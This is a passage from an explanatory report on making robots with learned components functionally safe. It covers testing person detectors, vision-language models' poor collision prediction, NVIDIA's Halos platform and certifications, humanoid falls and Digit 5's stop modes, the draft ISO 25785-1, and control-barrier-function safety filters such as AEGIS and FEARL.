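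Tests can concentrate on situations where the network is most likely to fail. Suppose one encounter in 100 involves somebody crouching or partly hidden, and the detector passes 3,000 varied tests of such cases without a miss. Its miss rate in these cases is then below one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, so they add less than one miss per 100,000 encounters overall. Establishing the same limit from ordinary encounters would take 300,000 of them. The smaller number of tests is enough only if the testers know how common the hard cases are and have thought of them all, and the easy cases still need tests of their own.

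While the robot is running, software can check for signs that the network's output is no longer reliable, such as a blocked camera or images unlike those in its training data, and make the robot slow down or stop. These checks work well when the whole image is affected, but they are less reliable at detecting that the network has missed one person in a bright, ordinary scene.

**Monitoring in the field.** Once the robot is in service, its owner can record near misses and disagreements between sensors. Agility Robotics, which is helping to write the ISO/IEC TS 22440 specification for AI in functional safety, recommends this for detecting unexpected conditions and drift. It also recommends measuring the AI's performance and detecting its failures. Monitoring can reveal a weakness sooner, but the first people to encounter it still need another protection.

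IEC's draft doesn't cover "proven in use" arguments, which rely on a component's past performance, so it provides no way to substitute service records for other evidence. Together, the four kinds of evidence can make a much stronger case than a fleet's operating hours. But engineers can't combine them into a single failure rate, as they can with the failure rates of a relay circuit's parts.

### Can a vision-language model recognise an impending collision?

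An alternative is to give the camera images to a general-purpose vision-language model, which accepts pictures and text and answers in text. Such models can describe a scene and explain why it looks dangerous. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests whether they can also detect when a robot's body is about to hit something.

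The researchers simulated 2,940 episodes in which a four-legged robot with an arm moved around homes with a person. For each of two tasks, they showed 450 short clips from these episodes, each made up of three moments, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. In one task, the models had to decide whether the robot was moving safely, touching its surroundings or touching the person. In the other, they had to warn of a collision before it happened. The simulator recorded every contact, so the correct answers didn't depend on anyone's judgement.

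Wang and colleagues scored the answers with macro-F1, which averages performance over the three categories and penalises missed cases and false positives. A perfect score is 100.

| | Current state | Early warning |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 56.2 (GPT-5.5) | 51.2 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Human expert | 74.1 | 75.3 |

On average, the models correctly identified 57 percent of impending collisions with the person but only 34 percent of those with furniture or walls. In about half of the errors on furniture and walls, the model warned of a collision with the person, which would still have stopped the robot. False alarms were also frequent. In clips where the robot and the person were close but didn't touch, GPT-5.5 raised an alarm 77 percent of the time when using the robot's and the person's own cameras. Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google trained for robotics, did so 34 percent of the time, but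 its overall scores were no better.

A top-down map of the movements cut Gemini Robotics-ER's false alarms to 6 percent, but its score for recognising the current state fell to 24.2. Adding two outside cameras raised GPT-5.5's score on that task from 50.9 to 56.2, which suggests that blocked views explain only a small part of the problem.

The human expert's results need careful interpretation because a single person labelled the clips, and the scores in the table come from the version with outside cameras. Even with those cameras, the expert raised false alarms in 22 percent of near misses. Stills from three moments may contain too little information for anyone to judge reliably. A purpose-built monitor would also know the robot's position and could measure distances directly, whereas these models had to estimate them from images.

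Those estimates were also poor on real recordings. In 50 clips of a mobile robot among people, GPT-5.5 judged whether the robot was currently too close with 52 percent accuracy, about the same as guessing. Its distance and movement estimates matched the motion-capture measurements only weakly. Newer models may do better, but timing would still be a problem. The simulated collisions with people came 0.17 to 0.67 seconds after the clip ended, and the arm in the earlier distance example needs 0.4 seconds to react and stop. Even a correct warning would often come too late, without counting the time the model takes to answer.

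A model like this might still be useful for detecting that a worker is carrying something hot or that a child has entered the room, but it shouldn't determine when the arm has to stop.

### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics and IGX Thor

Companies are nevertheless building equipment to run learned detectors as part of a safety function, the use that ISO/IEC TR 5469 calls level A1. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a set of hardware and software for doing this. Its computer, IGX Thor, runs neural networks on its main processors and has a separate "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clock and connections, which can still send a stop signal if the main processors crash. Agility plans to run Digit 5's onboard detection of people on IGX Thor.

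Halos also includes a design that uses cameras mounted around the building. NVIDIA explains that a neural network detects and tracks people and vehicles in the images. Other software combines the views, discards outdated information and reports events such as a person entering a marked area. A simple program on the safety island then decides whether to stop the robot, change its speed or leave it alone. A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and unfamiliar images, and returns the robot to its onboard protections if it finds any.

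For the forklift that keeps stopping inside a trailer, the system does the opposite. While the forklift is inside and the cameras show nobody in the loading area, the system switches off the onboard protection so that the forklift can work at full speed. The system switches the protection back on when a worker steps into the area.

This raises output, but it makes safety depend far more on the learned detector. If the cameras only added stops to a working scanner, the scanner would still protect a person they missed. Here, a missed person may be near a forklift whose own protection is off. The monitor helps when a light fails or steam covers a lens, but it may not flag a clear image in which the network overlooks someone crouching behind a pallet. A locked gate across the loading area would provide a second barrier that doesn't depend on the cameras.

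### Which certificates exist

NVIDIA's announcement says Halos is ready for robot makers to build on, but it names no robotics safety certificate for IGX Thor or Halos. It says the German testing company TÜV Rheinland "is inspecting" both for certification readiness. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes the robotics hardware as "safety certifiable". Another company, TÜV SÜD, had already examined the Thor chip and Halos Core, the basic operating software, under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. NVIDIA's investor page calls this an inspection, while Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) refers to certification of Halos Core.

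TÜV Rheinland has also inspected the safety concept for the trailer system, which is an earlier step than certifying a finished product. NVIDIA's own laboratory, which is accredited by a US body, issues inspection certificates to companies that use Halos. NVIDIA says these companies must still take the certificate to an outside agency for final certification, but buyers could easily mistake the inspection certificate for the final one.

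Some sensors do have safety certificates. All About Industries' *Sonair unveils world's first safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for robots* reports that the certifier exida has approved a sensor that uses ultrasound to detect objects in three dimensions. It meets PL d and SIL 2, with fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* adds that the assessment used IEC 61496, the standard that covers testing of detection as well as electronics.

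Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced a camera that uses AI to detect people near machinery and stop the machine, with a certificate for SIL 1 under the European edition of IEC 61508. That is one level below SIL 2, the default in ISO 10218-2 for a robot's protective stop. To use such a camera as the only trigger for that stop, a designer would have to justify the lower level in a more thorough risk assessment, and would still need separate evidence of how often the camera misses people.

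## What if stopping the robot is itself dangerous?

A detector that finds every person is still useful only if the robot can then do something safe. The palletiser is bolted to the floor, and its brakes hold the arm still without power. A two-legged humanoid without power falls over, possibly onto the person whose approach triggered the stop. Engineers call such a robot dynamically stable because it has to keep balancing itself to stay upright.

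### When standing still leaves someone in danger

A bolted-down arm can also be dangerous at a standstill. If it has pinned a worker's hand against a table, a protective stop keeps the motors from pressing harder, but the brakes then lock the arm in place with the hand still trapped. The worker needs the arm to back away. Releasing the brakes manually could make things worse if gravity then pulls the arm down.

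In a handover, the right response changes partway through. Suppose a robot and a worker are both holding a 20-kilogram crate. The robot has to hold on until the worker has a firm grip, or the crate may land on somebody's feet. Once the worker has taken the weight and started to walk away, a gripper that stays closed can pull the worker off balance.

| Situation | Danger if the robot just stops | Safer response |
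|---|---|---|
| The arm has pinned a hand against a table | The hand stays trapped | Back away slowly |
| The robot and a worker both hold a crate | The robot drops the crate or won't let go | Hold on until the worker has the weight, then release |
| The robot holds a pan of hot oil over a burner | The oil keeps heating, or an unpowered gripper drops the pan | Put the pan down away from the heat |
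| A humanoid is in the middle of a step | The robot falls | Put the foot down, then stand or sit |

All of these responses need powered, controlled movement, which a conventional stop is meant to end.

A walking robot also needs room to stop. Its body tips forward between steps, so it must put its next foot far enough ahead to stay up. Engineers can calculate this distance using the capture point, a stability measure discussed in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group at the engineering association IEEE. In the simplest model, the capture point lies v√(h/g) ahead of the robot's centre of mass, where v is its forward speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is gravity. For a centre of mass 0.9 metres high and moving at 1 m/s, the distance is about 30 centimetres. If the robot's toes reach only 10 centimetres ahead of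 its centre of mass, it must be moving slower than about 0.33 m/s to stop without another step. At 1 m/s it has to step again, even if a person is standing in front of it.

### How Digit's stop changed

Agility Robotics has described difficulties with stopping Digit, its warehouse humanoid. The third generation's only safety function was a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if it lost communication with the controller.

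At the palletiser, a lost signal leaves people protected because it stops the arm. On Digit, it created a new danger.

Agility Robotics next put a safety controller inside the robot, where it can intervene if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. The company also added a category 1 stop, which brings a machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling. The robot now makes the same controlled stop if it loses communication. In March 2025, Agility Robotics presented its new safety features as a step towards "cooperatively safe" humanoids, which share a space with people without barriers but keep a safe distance.

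The company still decided that this wasn't enough to guarantee people's safety, and kept its deployed robots behind barriers. That was sensible, because a controlled stop works only while the motors, battery and balance software do. An industrial arm's brakes can still hold it if its drives fail, but a humanoid has no equivalent backup, since cutting its power makes it fall.

Melonee Wise, then the company's chief product officer, said in 2025 that no cooperatively safe humanoid existed (Tech Briefs, 2025). Wise listed seven unsolved problems, including how a robot should respond to a hazard and how it should control its payload. Wheeled warehouse robots stay safe mostly by avoiding contact, but people buy humanoids to pick things up.

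### Digit 5 and its three responses

Barriers also limit how many robots a customer can use. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg in an interview carried by Claims Journal that a warehouse can't take 150 robots if each needs its own plexiglass walls. The company's answer is Digit 5, which it announced on 15 September 2026 in the press release *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (Agility Robotics, 2026).

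The robot watches for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to the company, quoted in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report, describes an independent safety controller that starts a graded response when somebody enters the danger area. Lights and sounds warn people before the robot moves.

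Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst says the safety system can intervene without a cloud connection, so a network failure should not disable it (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand*, 2026). The company is also working with FORT Robotics on a handheld stop device and on sensing that extends beyond the robot's own sensors (Koetsier, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, 2026). Unlike a button on the robot's body, a handheld device lets the person pressing it stand where the robot won't fall on them.

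Agility expects to give some customers early access in the first half of 2027 and to start general sales at the end of that year. The logistics company GXO plans to introduce Digit at two more sites in early 2027, but will begin with the older Digit 4.

Nearly everything known about Digit 5's safety comes from its maker, and none of these news reports includes an independent test. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's interviewee says the company has already solved cooperative safety, but in November 2026 MoveTheNeedle.news still described it as a development objective. Bloomberg reports that legged humanoids remain less predictable than similar wheeled machines and pose a bigger risk to people nearby. The three responses are plausible, but buyers will need to know how long each takes and how often it ends in a fall.

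### How far a falling robot can reach

Digit 5 is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms, about twice the average of 66 kilograms that Prather and Keller give for current humanoids. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres in a fall, it releases about 1,000 joules, nearly four times as much as the 15-kilogram carton that fell from a shelf in the earlier example. If a rigid post of the same height toppled, its top would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. Sitting helps because the robot then has less far to fall, and halving the drop halves the energy.

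The study group's chapter on stability gives one illustration of how separation monitoring might account for falls. When a person comes near, the robot could keep both feet on the ground and take a pose from which it would fall away from the person if it lost power. The protected zone might have a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for the speed and direction of its body. But Digit 5 can work at a height of 2.2 metres, so if it fell with its arms raised, it could reach about 40 centimetres beyond a zone based on its height.

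People can also walk into the zone during the fall. A rigid post 1.81 metres tall that starts from rest at a lean of five degrees takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the floor. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 2.1 metres in that time. Adding the post's height, someone who doesn't notice the fall would have to be about 3.9 metres away when it begins to stay clear, and farther if the robot is walking towards them.

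This makes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's advice look reasonable. Robotics & Automation News (2025) quotes him as telling people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He is concerned that today's humanoids have stiff structures and use a lot of energy to keep their balance, which can make a fall dangerous. His essay behind the advice, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, treats safety near walking robots as a problem that engineers still have to solve. Brooks has an interest in the matter because he co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, but the physics supports keeping well back.

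Falling away from people is a good aim when one person is nearby, but a robot with a worker on each side may have no safe direction to fall. The chapter also suggests softer contact points, a lower centre of gravity, airbags, and overhead gantries in hazardous areas. Under ISO 12100, a designer should consider changes to the robot's design before adding a safety function. On a flat warehouse floor, this could mean a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power, which removes most of the danger of falling. A designer who wants legs should be able to explain why the robot needs them.

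### Why performance levels don't fit balance well

A humanoid that loses its balance can hurt someone, so keeping its balance becomes part of its safety system. Prather and Keller's report finds that the usual safety grades (performance levels and safety integrity levels) are poorly suited to balancing. They work well for a relatively simple function such as a gate switch, but whether a robot recovers from a stumble depends on its pose, its load, the floor and how hard somebody bumped into it.

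Suppose a humanoid stumbles once in an eight-hour shift and recovers 999 times out of 1,000. It then falls once every 8,000 hours, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, which is too often for even the lowest performance level. On a wetter floor it might stumble twice as often and fall every 4,000 hours, even though its parts are just as reliable. The report therefore recommends looking at how often a behaviour succeeds under particular conditions, much as ISO 21448 does for automated driving.

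Most safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards, but a humanoid may need to take a step or swing its arms to avoid falling, and that movement could hit someone. The study group concludes that designers can't eliminate the danger of instability in such robots, only reduce it and assess what remains.

To measure that remaining danger, the study group proposes tests in which people push or pull a standing robot, make it carry different loads or knock it over. Testers would record the largest push it withstands, how often it recovers, how hard it hits the ground and what pose it ends in. When the report came out in September 2025, no published standard contained test methods specifically for humanoids. The study group acknowledges that good results on a fixed set of tests don't prove a robot will do well at real work, where it may be turning, reaching and carrying a box at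 the same time.

### What the draft ISO 25785-1 covers

Existing robot safety standards mostly assume a fixed or naturally stable base. The study group found one exception, the American standard R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots, which doesn't exclude legged robots. However, it covers only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

A planned type-C standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. Its committee is still reviewing a draft. The scope published by ISO covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have any number of legs, wheels or arms, so the standard would include robot dogs and balancing two-wheeled machines as well as humanoids. The draft applies to the intended use and to misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, but only in workplaces that exclude the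 public or restrict public access, so it doesn't cover homes.

Two of the draft's exclusions matter for stopping. The draft doesn't cover robots whose speed and direction are entirely under a person's remote control, such as a humanoid steered from another room, or hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids. A maker might therefore follow the standard's rules on balance and still have to work out separately what a robot carrying acid should do when someone approaches. A planned second part will cover how integrators build the robots into particular applications.

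The published scope covers all significant hazards, which must include falls, but it sets no limits on how a robot may fall, how quickly it must stop or which poses count as safe. The IEEE chapter may be the best public guide to the committee's thinking. One of its co-authors, Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, helped lead the US delegation working on the standard, and the project leader, Kevin Reese, came from Agility Robotics, according to Tech Briefs. The chapter lists the handling of failures and the lack of test methods among the problems for the ISO working group. Manufacturers normally help write standards, and few other people know as much about balancing robots, but they also have products to sell under the limits they set.

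### Choosing between several safe states

An industrial arm can simply stop when its sensors give an unclear result, but no single response is safest for a humanoid in every situation. A humanoid is tall and might fall if it stands still, stepping aside could take it into somebody else's path, and sitting down requires time and space.

Suppose a robot takes two seconds to sit down and a person is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. From four metres away, the person arrives in 2.5 seconds, so the robot can finish sitting first. From three metres away, the person arrives in 1.9 seconds and could reach the robot while its knees and hips are still moving. The robot may then do better to stand still with both feet on the floor, unless it is already losing its balance.

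A person or software has to make that choice. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Ars Technica that Digit 5 can choose its response "depending on exactly what sort of human presence is detected", as Tangermann reports. A laser scanner at the palletiser only has to detect whether its field is clear. But if the response depends on a more detailed judgement about a person, a wrong judgement can cause harm even when the robot has detected the person in time. For instance, the robot might step aside for a worker in front and bump into a colleague behind it.

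The software that chooses the robot's response would be part of the safety function. If it depends on a learned model, the maker needs the same kind of evidence for it as for a learned detector of people, with separate tests for each response.

Designers can avoid part of this problem by basing the choice on a few direct measurements. The robot could be allowed to sit only if both feet are on the floor, its hands are empty and the nearest person is too far away to walk to it before it has sat down. It could be allowed to step aside only into space that its sensors have just found empty. Otherwise it would stand still. This rule would sometimes lead to a worse response than a clever model would, but an engineer can read it and test its limits, and in most workplaces that seems to matter more.

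A robot could also shut down only some of its parts. In the McKinsey interview, Agility describes a robot that powers off parts of itself when it recognises a person. Cutting power to the arms while the legs continue to balance would keep a gripper from reaching towards someone. But humanoids may swing their arms to stay upright, and an arm without power may drop what it is carrying, so even a partial shutdown requires the robot to track what the arm is doing.

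### Approved exits for each stage of an action

A more general proposal is for engineers to decide in advance how a robot should break off each stage of an action. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, calls for "approved exit states" and argues that stopping midway through a physical action can create risks of its own. For a robot that moves a crate, the exits might be:

- **Reaching for the crate:** stop.
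- **Lifting it:** lower it again.
- **Carrying it:** put it down at the nearest marked place.
- **Handing it over:** hold on until the worker has the weight.

Factories have long used parts of this idea. PackML, a set of standard states for packaging machines, distinguishes pausing a machine from aborting its work, and a valve can have a spring that moves it to a chosen position if the power fails. Gill-Lakhowal advises companies to check whether such arrangements cover everything an autonomous robot does.

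The proposal is mainly about withdrawing a robot's permission to act, which is different from detecting a hazard. A robot carrying hot oil can take ten seconds to put the pan down if a manager cancels the order, but it may have less than half a second to react if a worker steps in front of it. Some stages therefore need both a slower exit and a protective stop, and the protective stop has to take priority unless stopping would be more dangerous.

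Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing the exits by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. This is a good way to find stages that designers forgot, but short ones are easy to miss. Suppose a ten-second action includes 0.2 seconds in which stopping would drop the crate. Each random test has a 2 percent chance of hitting that moment, so testers would need about 150 tests for a 95 percent chance of hitting it. They could save time by concentrating on moments when the gripper opens or closes, a foot leaves the floor or a person takes hold of something. Companies should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors, because that delay adds to the distance people need to keep from the robot.

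Approved exits suit robots whose work has clear stages. The palletiser's program tracks which step it is on, as did the one on the motor production line in Pohang. A learned policy may not label its stages, so the designer would have to infer them from measurements such as the force in the gripper or the weight on each foot. These can show that the bench robot is holding something, but not that the object is a hot soldering iron, which shouldn't be put down on paper towels. A metal tray within the arm's reach could serve as the exit for both hot and cold objects.

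The exit also has to work when the policy has gone wrong, so the policy shouldn't control it. An ordinary program can lower a fixed arm's load onto the tray, but every exit for a humanoid depends on software that keeps the robot balanced. This balancing software may itself be a learned policy, and it is hard to make as simple as the reserve controller in a Simplex design. The 12 successful stops in the earlier humanoid trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that an exit fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 successes in a row, under the loads and floor conditions that customers will have.

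## Can a filter on the robot's actions do better than a stop?

Even a stop that never fails interrupts the robot's work. The robot loses time braking, restarting and getting back up to speed, and in a busy workplace these delays add up. In the simulation by Parma and colleagues, the arm that obeyed the standard separation rule averaged 15 percent of its planned speed. An owner whose robot stands still most of the day has a reason to weaken its protection.

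Researchers have therefore looked for ways to correct an unsafe command and let the work continue. A safety filter is software between the policy and the motors that changes unsafe commands into similar safe ones. If the policy sends the gripper towards a worker's elbow, the filter might slow the gripper or steer it round the elbow. The filter keeps as much of the original command as possible, whereas a Simplex design replaces the untrusted controller's command altogether.

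### Control barrier functions

Many of these filters use a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) gives an early account of the method. The designer starts with a function h that is zero or positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. In the simplest case, h is the distance to a person minus the smallest gap the designer will allow.

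The filter then limits how fast h can fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. When h is large, it can fall quickly. As the robot gets closer to danger, h has to fall more slowly, and at zero it must not fall at all. If the inequality always holds, h shrinks no faster than h₀e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never crosses it.

At each control step, the filter looks for the command closest to the policy's that satisfies the inequality. If the policy's own command satisfies it, the filter leaves that command unchanged. According to the definition in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), h is a control barrier function only if the robot has at least one suitable command in every state.

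Suppose a gripper moves straight towards a person who is standing still, and the gap must stay at least 0.5 metres. Then h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance, and h falls at the gripper's speed v. The inequality becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5). With α at 2 per second and a policy that always asks for 1 m/s, the filter does the following:

| Distance to the person | h | Highest permitted speed | Speed after filtering |
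|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 m | 1.00 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.50 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.25 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.10 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gripper slows smoothly over the last half metre. Only movement towards the person counts, so it could still move sideways at full speed.

If the person walks towards the gripper at 1.6 m/s, the limit becomes v ≤ 2h − 1.6. The gripper may approach at up to 0.4 m/s when the person is 1.5 metres away, must stop approaching at 1.3 metres and must back away at 0.6 m/s or more at one metre. If it can't retreat faster than 1 m/s, no command satisfies the inequality once the person is closer than 0.8 metres. The function that worked for a standing person is therefore not a control barrier function for a walking one.

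A real arm also can't change speed instantly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* points out that the inequality has to depend directly on the command. If the command sets the arm's acceleration, an h that measures only distance doesn't meet this requirement, because acceleration changes the speed first and the distance only later. One solution is to include the braking distance in h.

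### A filter built on the ISO separation rule

Parma and colleagues chose that solution. Their h is the smallest gap there would be if the arm began braking now, minus 0.25 metres. They assume a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and a deceleration of 2.5 m/s². The controller recalculates h 500 times a second using the person's measured speed and acceleration, whereas the standard rule in their comparison assumes that the person approaches at 1.6 m/s.

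Suppose somebody stands still one metre from an arm approaching at 1 m/s. The arm would cover 0.15 metres before braking and 0.20 metres while braking, so the smallest gap would be 0.65 metres and h would be 0.40 metres. The filter lets the arm continue at full speed. With the same settings, the standard rule would limit it to about 0.56 m/s.

They tested two versions on a UR10e arm hanging from the ceiling, both in simulation and in reality. A stereo camera tracked 18 points on the person's body, and a radar sensor provided a second check on the person's position. One version could swerve freely. The other slowed down along its planned path and could leave it only by a limited amount. In simulation, they performed as follows:

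| | Standard rule | Free to swerve | Slows, with limited swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Planned positions reached | 100% | 63% | 93% |
| Average deviation from the path | None | 3.8 cm | 1.4 cm |

The swerving arm completed the most cycles, but it missed over a third of its planned positions and swung into the operator's workspace. In pick-and-place work, a missed position may mean a part left behind. Multiplying the cycles by the share of positions reached gives about 625 for the swerving arm and 733 for the slower one, so the slower arm probably did more useful work.

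The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain came from correcting commands, because the filter also made a less cautious assumption about people. If the person in the example suddenly walked forward at 1.6 m/s, they would reach the arm while it was still moving at about 0.3 m/s. In the real tests, h became negative when the person moved quickly towards the robot, sometimes while the arm was still approaching them. The controller then braked or reversed the arm. Parma and colleagues conclude that their framework "mathematically guarantees safety", which is hard to reconcile with those test results. They suggest increasing the 0.25-metre margin, but that would lose some of the gain in output.

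The software is also far from a certified safety function. It ran in Python on a desktop processor and missed its two-millisecond deadline in 0.0004 percent of control cycles, or about once every eight minutes. Each time, the arm repeated its previous command. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels only two millimetres during one repeated command, but an assessor would want proof that the software can't miss many deadlines in a row.

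### A safety layer for vision-language-action models

A filter for a vision-language-action model also has to identify what the robot should avoid. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add a layer called AEGIS to π0.5 without retraining the model. A separate vision-language model uses the instruction and a view of the scene to name the single most important obstacle, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds the carton in the image, and depth cameras measure its position. AEGIS then fits one ellipsoid around the carton and another around the gripper, and uses a control barrier function to keep them apart.

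The researchers tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated scenes with 50 attempts at each. When the arm could both move and turn its gripper, AEGIS raised the share of attempts without a collision from 17.1 to 68.9 percent. Task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 percent, partly because the arm less often knocked over objects that then blocked its way. But nearly a third of attempts still ended in a collision, and the obstacles were household objects that did not move unless the arm hit them.

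AEGIS protects only the gripper, so the forearm can still hit something. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the protection to the wrist and forearm and tracks the obstacle as it moves. In simulation, this cut the collision rate from 66 to 27 percent. In tests on a small real arm, 11 of 16 attempts without the filter ended in contact, compared with three of 16 when it was on.

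Those obstacles moved at five centimetres a second. A person walks 32 times faster and covers 40 centimetres in the quarter of a second between the filter's updates of an obstacle's position. The filter would need much faster tracking before it could protect people.

### Confining safety to a network small enough to verify

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes a different design, called FEARL. A large network reads the images and the instruction and condenses them into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network combines that list with simple sensor readings, such as laser distances, and chooses the action. The small network has only two layers of 32 units, so verification software can analyse it before the robot goes into service.

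The software checks whether the small network follows rules such as "don't drive forward when an obstacle is close ahead". The check covers every list the large network could produce, so a certified result holds even if the large network's list is completely wrong about the scene. Where the software can't certify the small network, a run-time shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones.

In one simulated test, a wheeled robot used a vision-language-action model to find its way around a room. The verifier certified 91.2 percent of the small network's possible inputs. The robot broke a safety rule in 2.7 percent of attempts without the shield and in none with it. Corsi and colleagues also tried a related version on a real robot, which collided in 27.8 percent of attempts without the shield and in none of 18 attempts with it. It reached its goal equally often in both cases. With only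 18 shielded attempts, that result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15 percent.

The verifier works by sampling, so its certificate can't rule out every unsafe input. In the simulations, the researchers aimed for 99.99 percent confidence that no more than 0.5 percent of the certified inputs were unsafe. The 0.5 percent is a share of possible inputs, and the robot might encounter the unsafe ones much more than 0.5 percent of the time. FEARL also covers only dangers that simple sensors can measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass near the edge of a table, which a laser scanner can't recognise as a problem.

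### A language model that writes the safety check

Engineers still have to write the rules that a filter or monitor enforces. To help with this, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, prompt a language model to act as a functional safety expert, interpret ISO 13849-1 and produce a formula that software can check. The language model is used only at the design stage. When the robot is running, a fixed program checks the formula and triggers a category 1 stop if someone is too close, so the system stops the robot rather than filtering its actions.

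Two small computers detect people independently, and each monitors the other for faults. Over 10,000 cycles across three scenes, they took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average to turn an image into a safety signal, and never more than 58. In tests with deliberate faults, they detected a stalled AI processor in about two milliseconds but needed two seconds to detect a failed sensor. The researchers are aiming for the category 3 structure and PL d but don't claim full certification.

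The formula shows why engineers must check what the language model produces. It requires a distance of at least the highest relative speed multiplied by the signal delay, plus 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. For the arm in the earlier distance example, this gives 2.6 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.15, or about 0.49 metres. The ISO separation formula gives 0.89 metres even without its allowances for reaching and position errors. The shorter distance leaves out most of the 0.48 metres a person walks while the arm is braking. ISO 13849-1 covers the reliability of safety functions, so an engineer would look elsewhere for a separation distance.

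### What the guarantees assume

The safety proof for a control barrier function applies to a mathematical model of the robot. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that with disturbances, the guarantee holds only for a relaxed version of the safe set. In the example with the standing person, suppose an unmodelled load makes the gripper approach up to 0.1 m/s faster than commanded. With α at 2, h can fall to −0.05, so the gap may shrink to 0.45 metres. A designer who knows the size of the error can enlarge the margin to compensate, but a robot with learned behaviour may be handed a load that nobody has measured.

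Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions in AEGIS to sensing errors. Their theorem assumes that the system has chosen the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. In practice, the vision-language model sometimes names the wrong object. The software also discards the farthest fifth of the measured points as likely errors, which can cut off part of a real object. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* warns that a correct intervention may come too late to help. Calculating the correction rarely causes the delay, since AEGIS does it in 0.36 milliseconds. Finding and tracking the hazard takes much longer.

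The proof also doesn't cover dangers that h leaves out. If h measures only the gap between the arm and the technician, it stays positive even when the bench robot drops the hot soldering iron in the bin.

Finally, there may be no safe command. If two workers approach an arm from opposite sides, moving away from one brings the arm closer to the other. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how designers can check in advance where safety requirements and motor limits conflict. Its main results apply to linear systems, and robot arms are nonlinear, so most designers still need a fallback. When no safe command exists, Parma and colleagues' controller brakes as hard as it can, while Agarwal's carries out the policy's original command, which is acceptable in an experiment but wrong near a person.

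### Corrections that confuse the policy

Corrections that make a robot safer can also make it fail more often at its task. Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS sometimes lifted the gripper higher than it had been in the training recordings, and the policy then behaved erratically. On long tasks with full movement, collisions became much rarer, but success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 percent. In the test with the vision-language-action model, FEARL's shield replaced only 1.13 percent of the actions, yet success fell from 80.1 to 68.2 percent.

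One remedy is to correct the plan before the policy has finished making it. π0.5 plans ten actions at a time, starting from random noise and refining them in steps. The method in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) checks the predicted path after each refinement, so the policy can adapt the rest of the plan to any correction. It succeeded in 76.75 percent of long tasks, compared with 43.75 percent for AEGIS. The comparison probably favours the new method, which took the obstacles' exact positions from the simulator, whereas the AEGIS figures match those that Hu and colleagues published for a system that had to find the obstacles with cameras.

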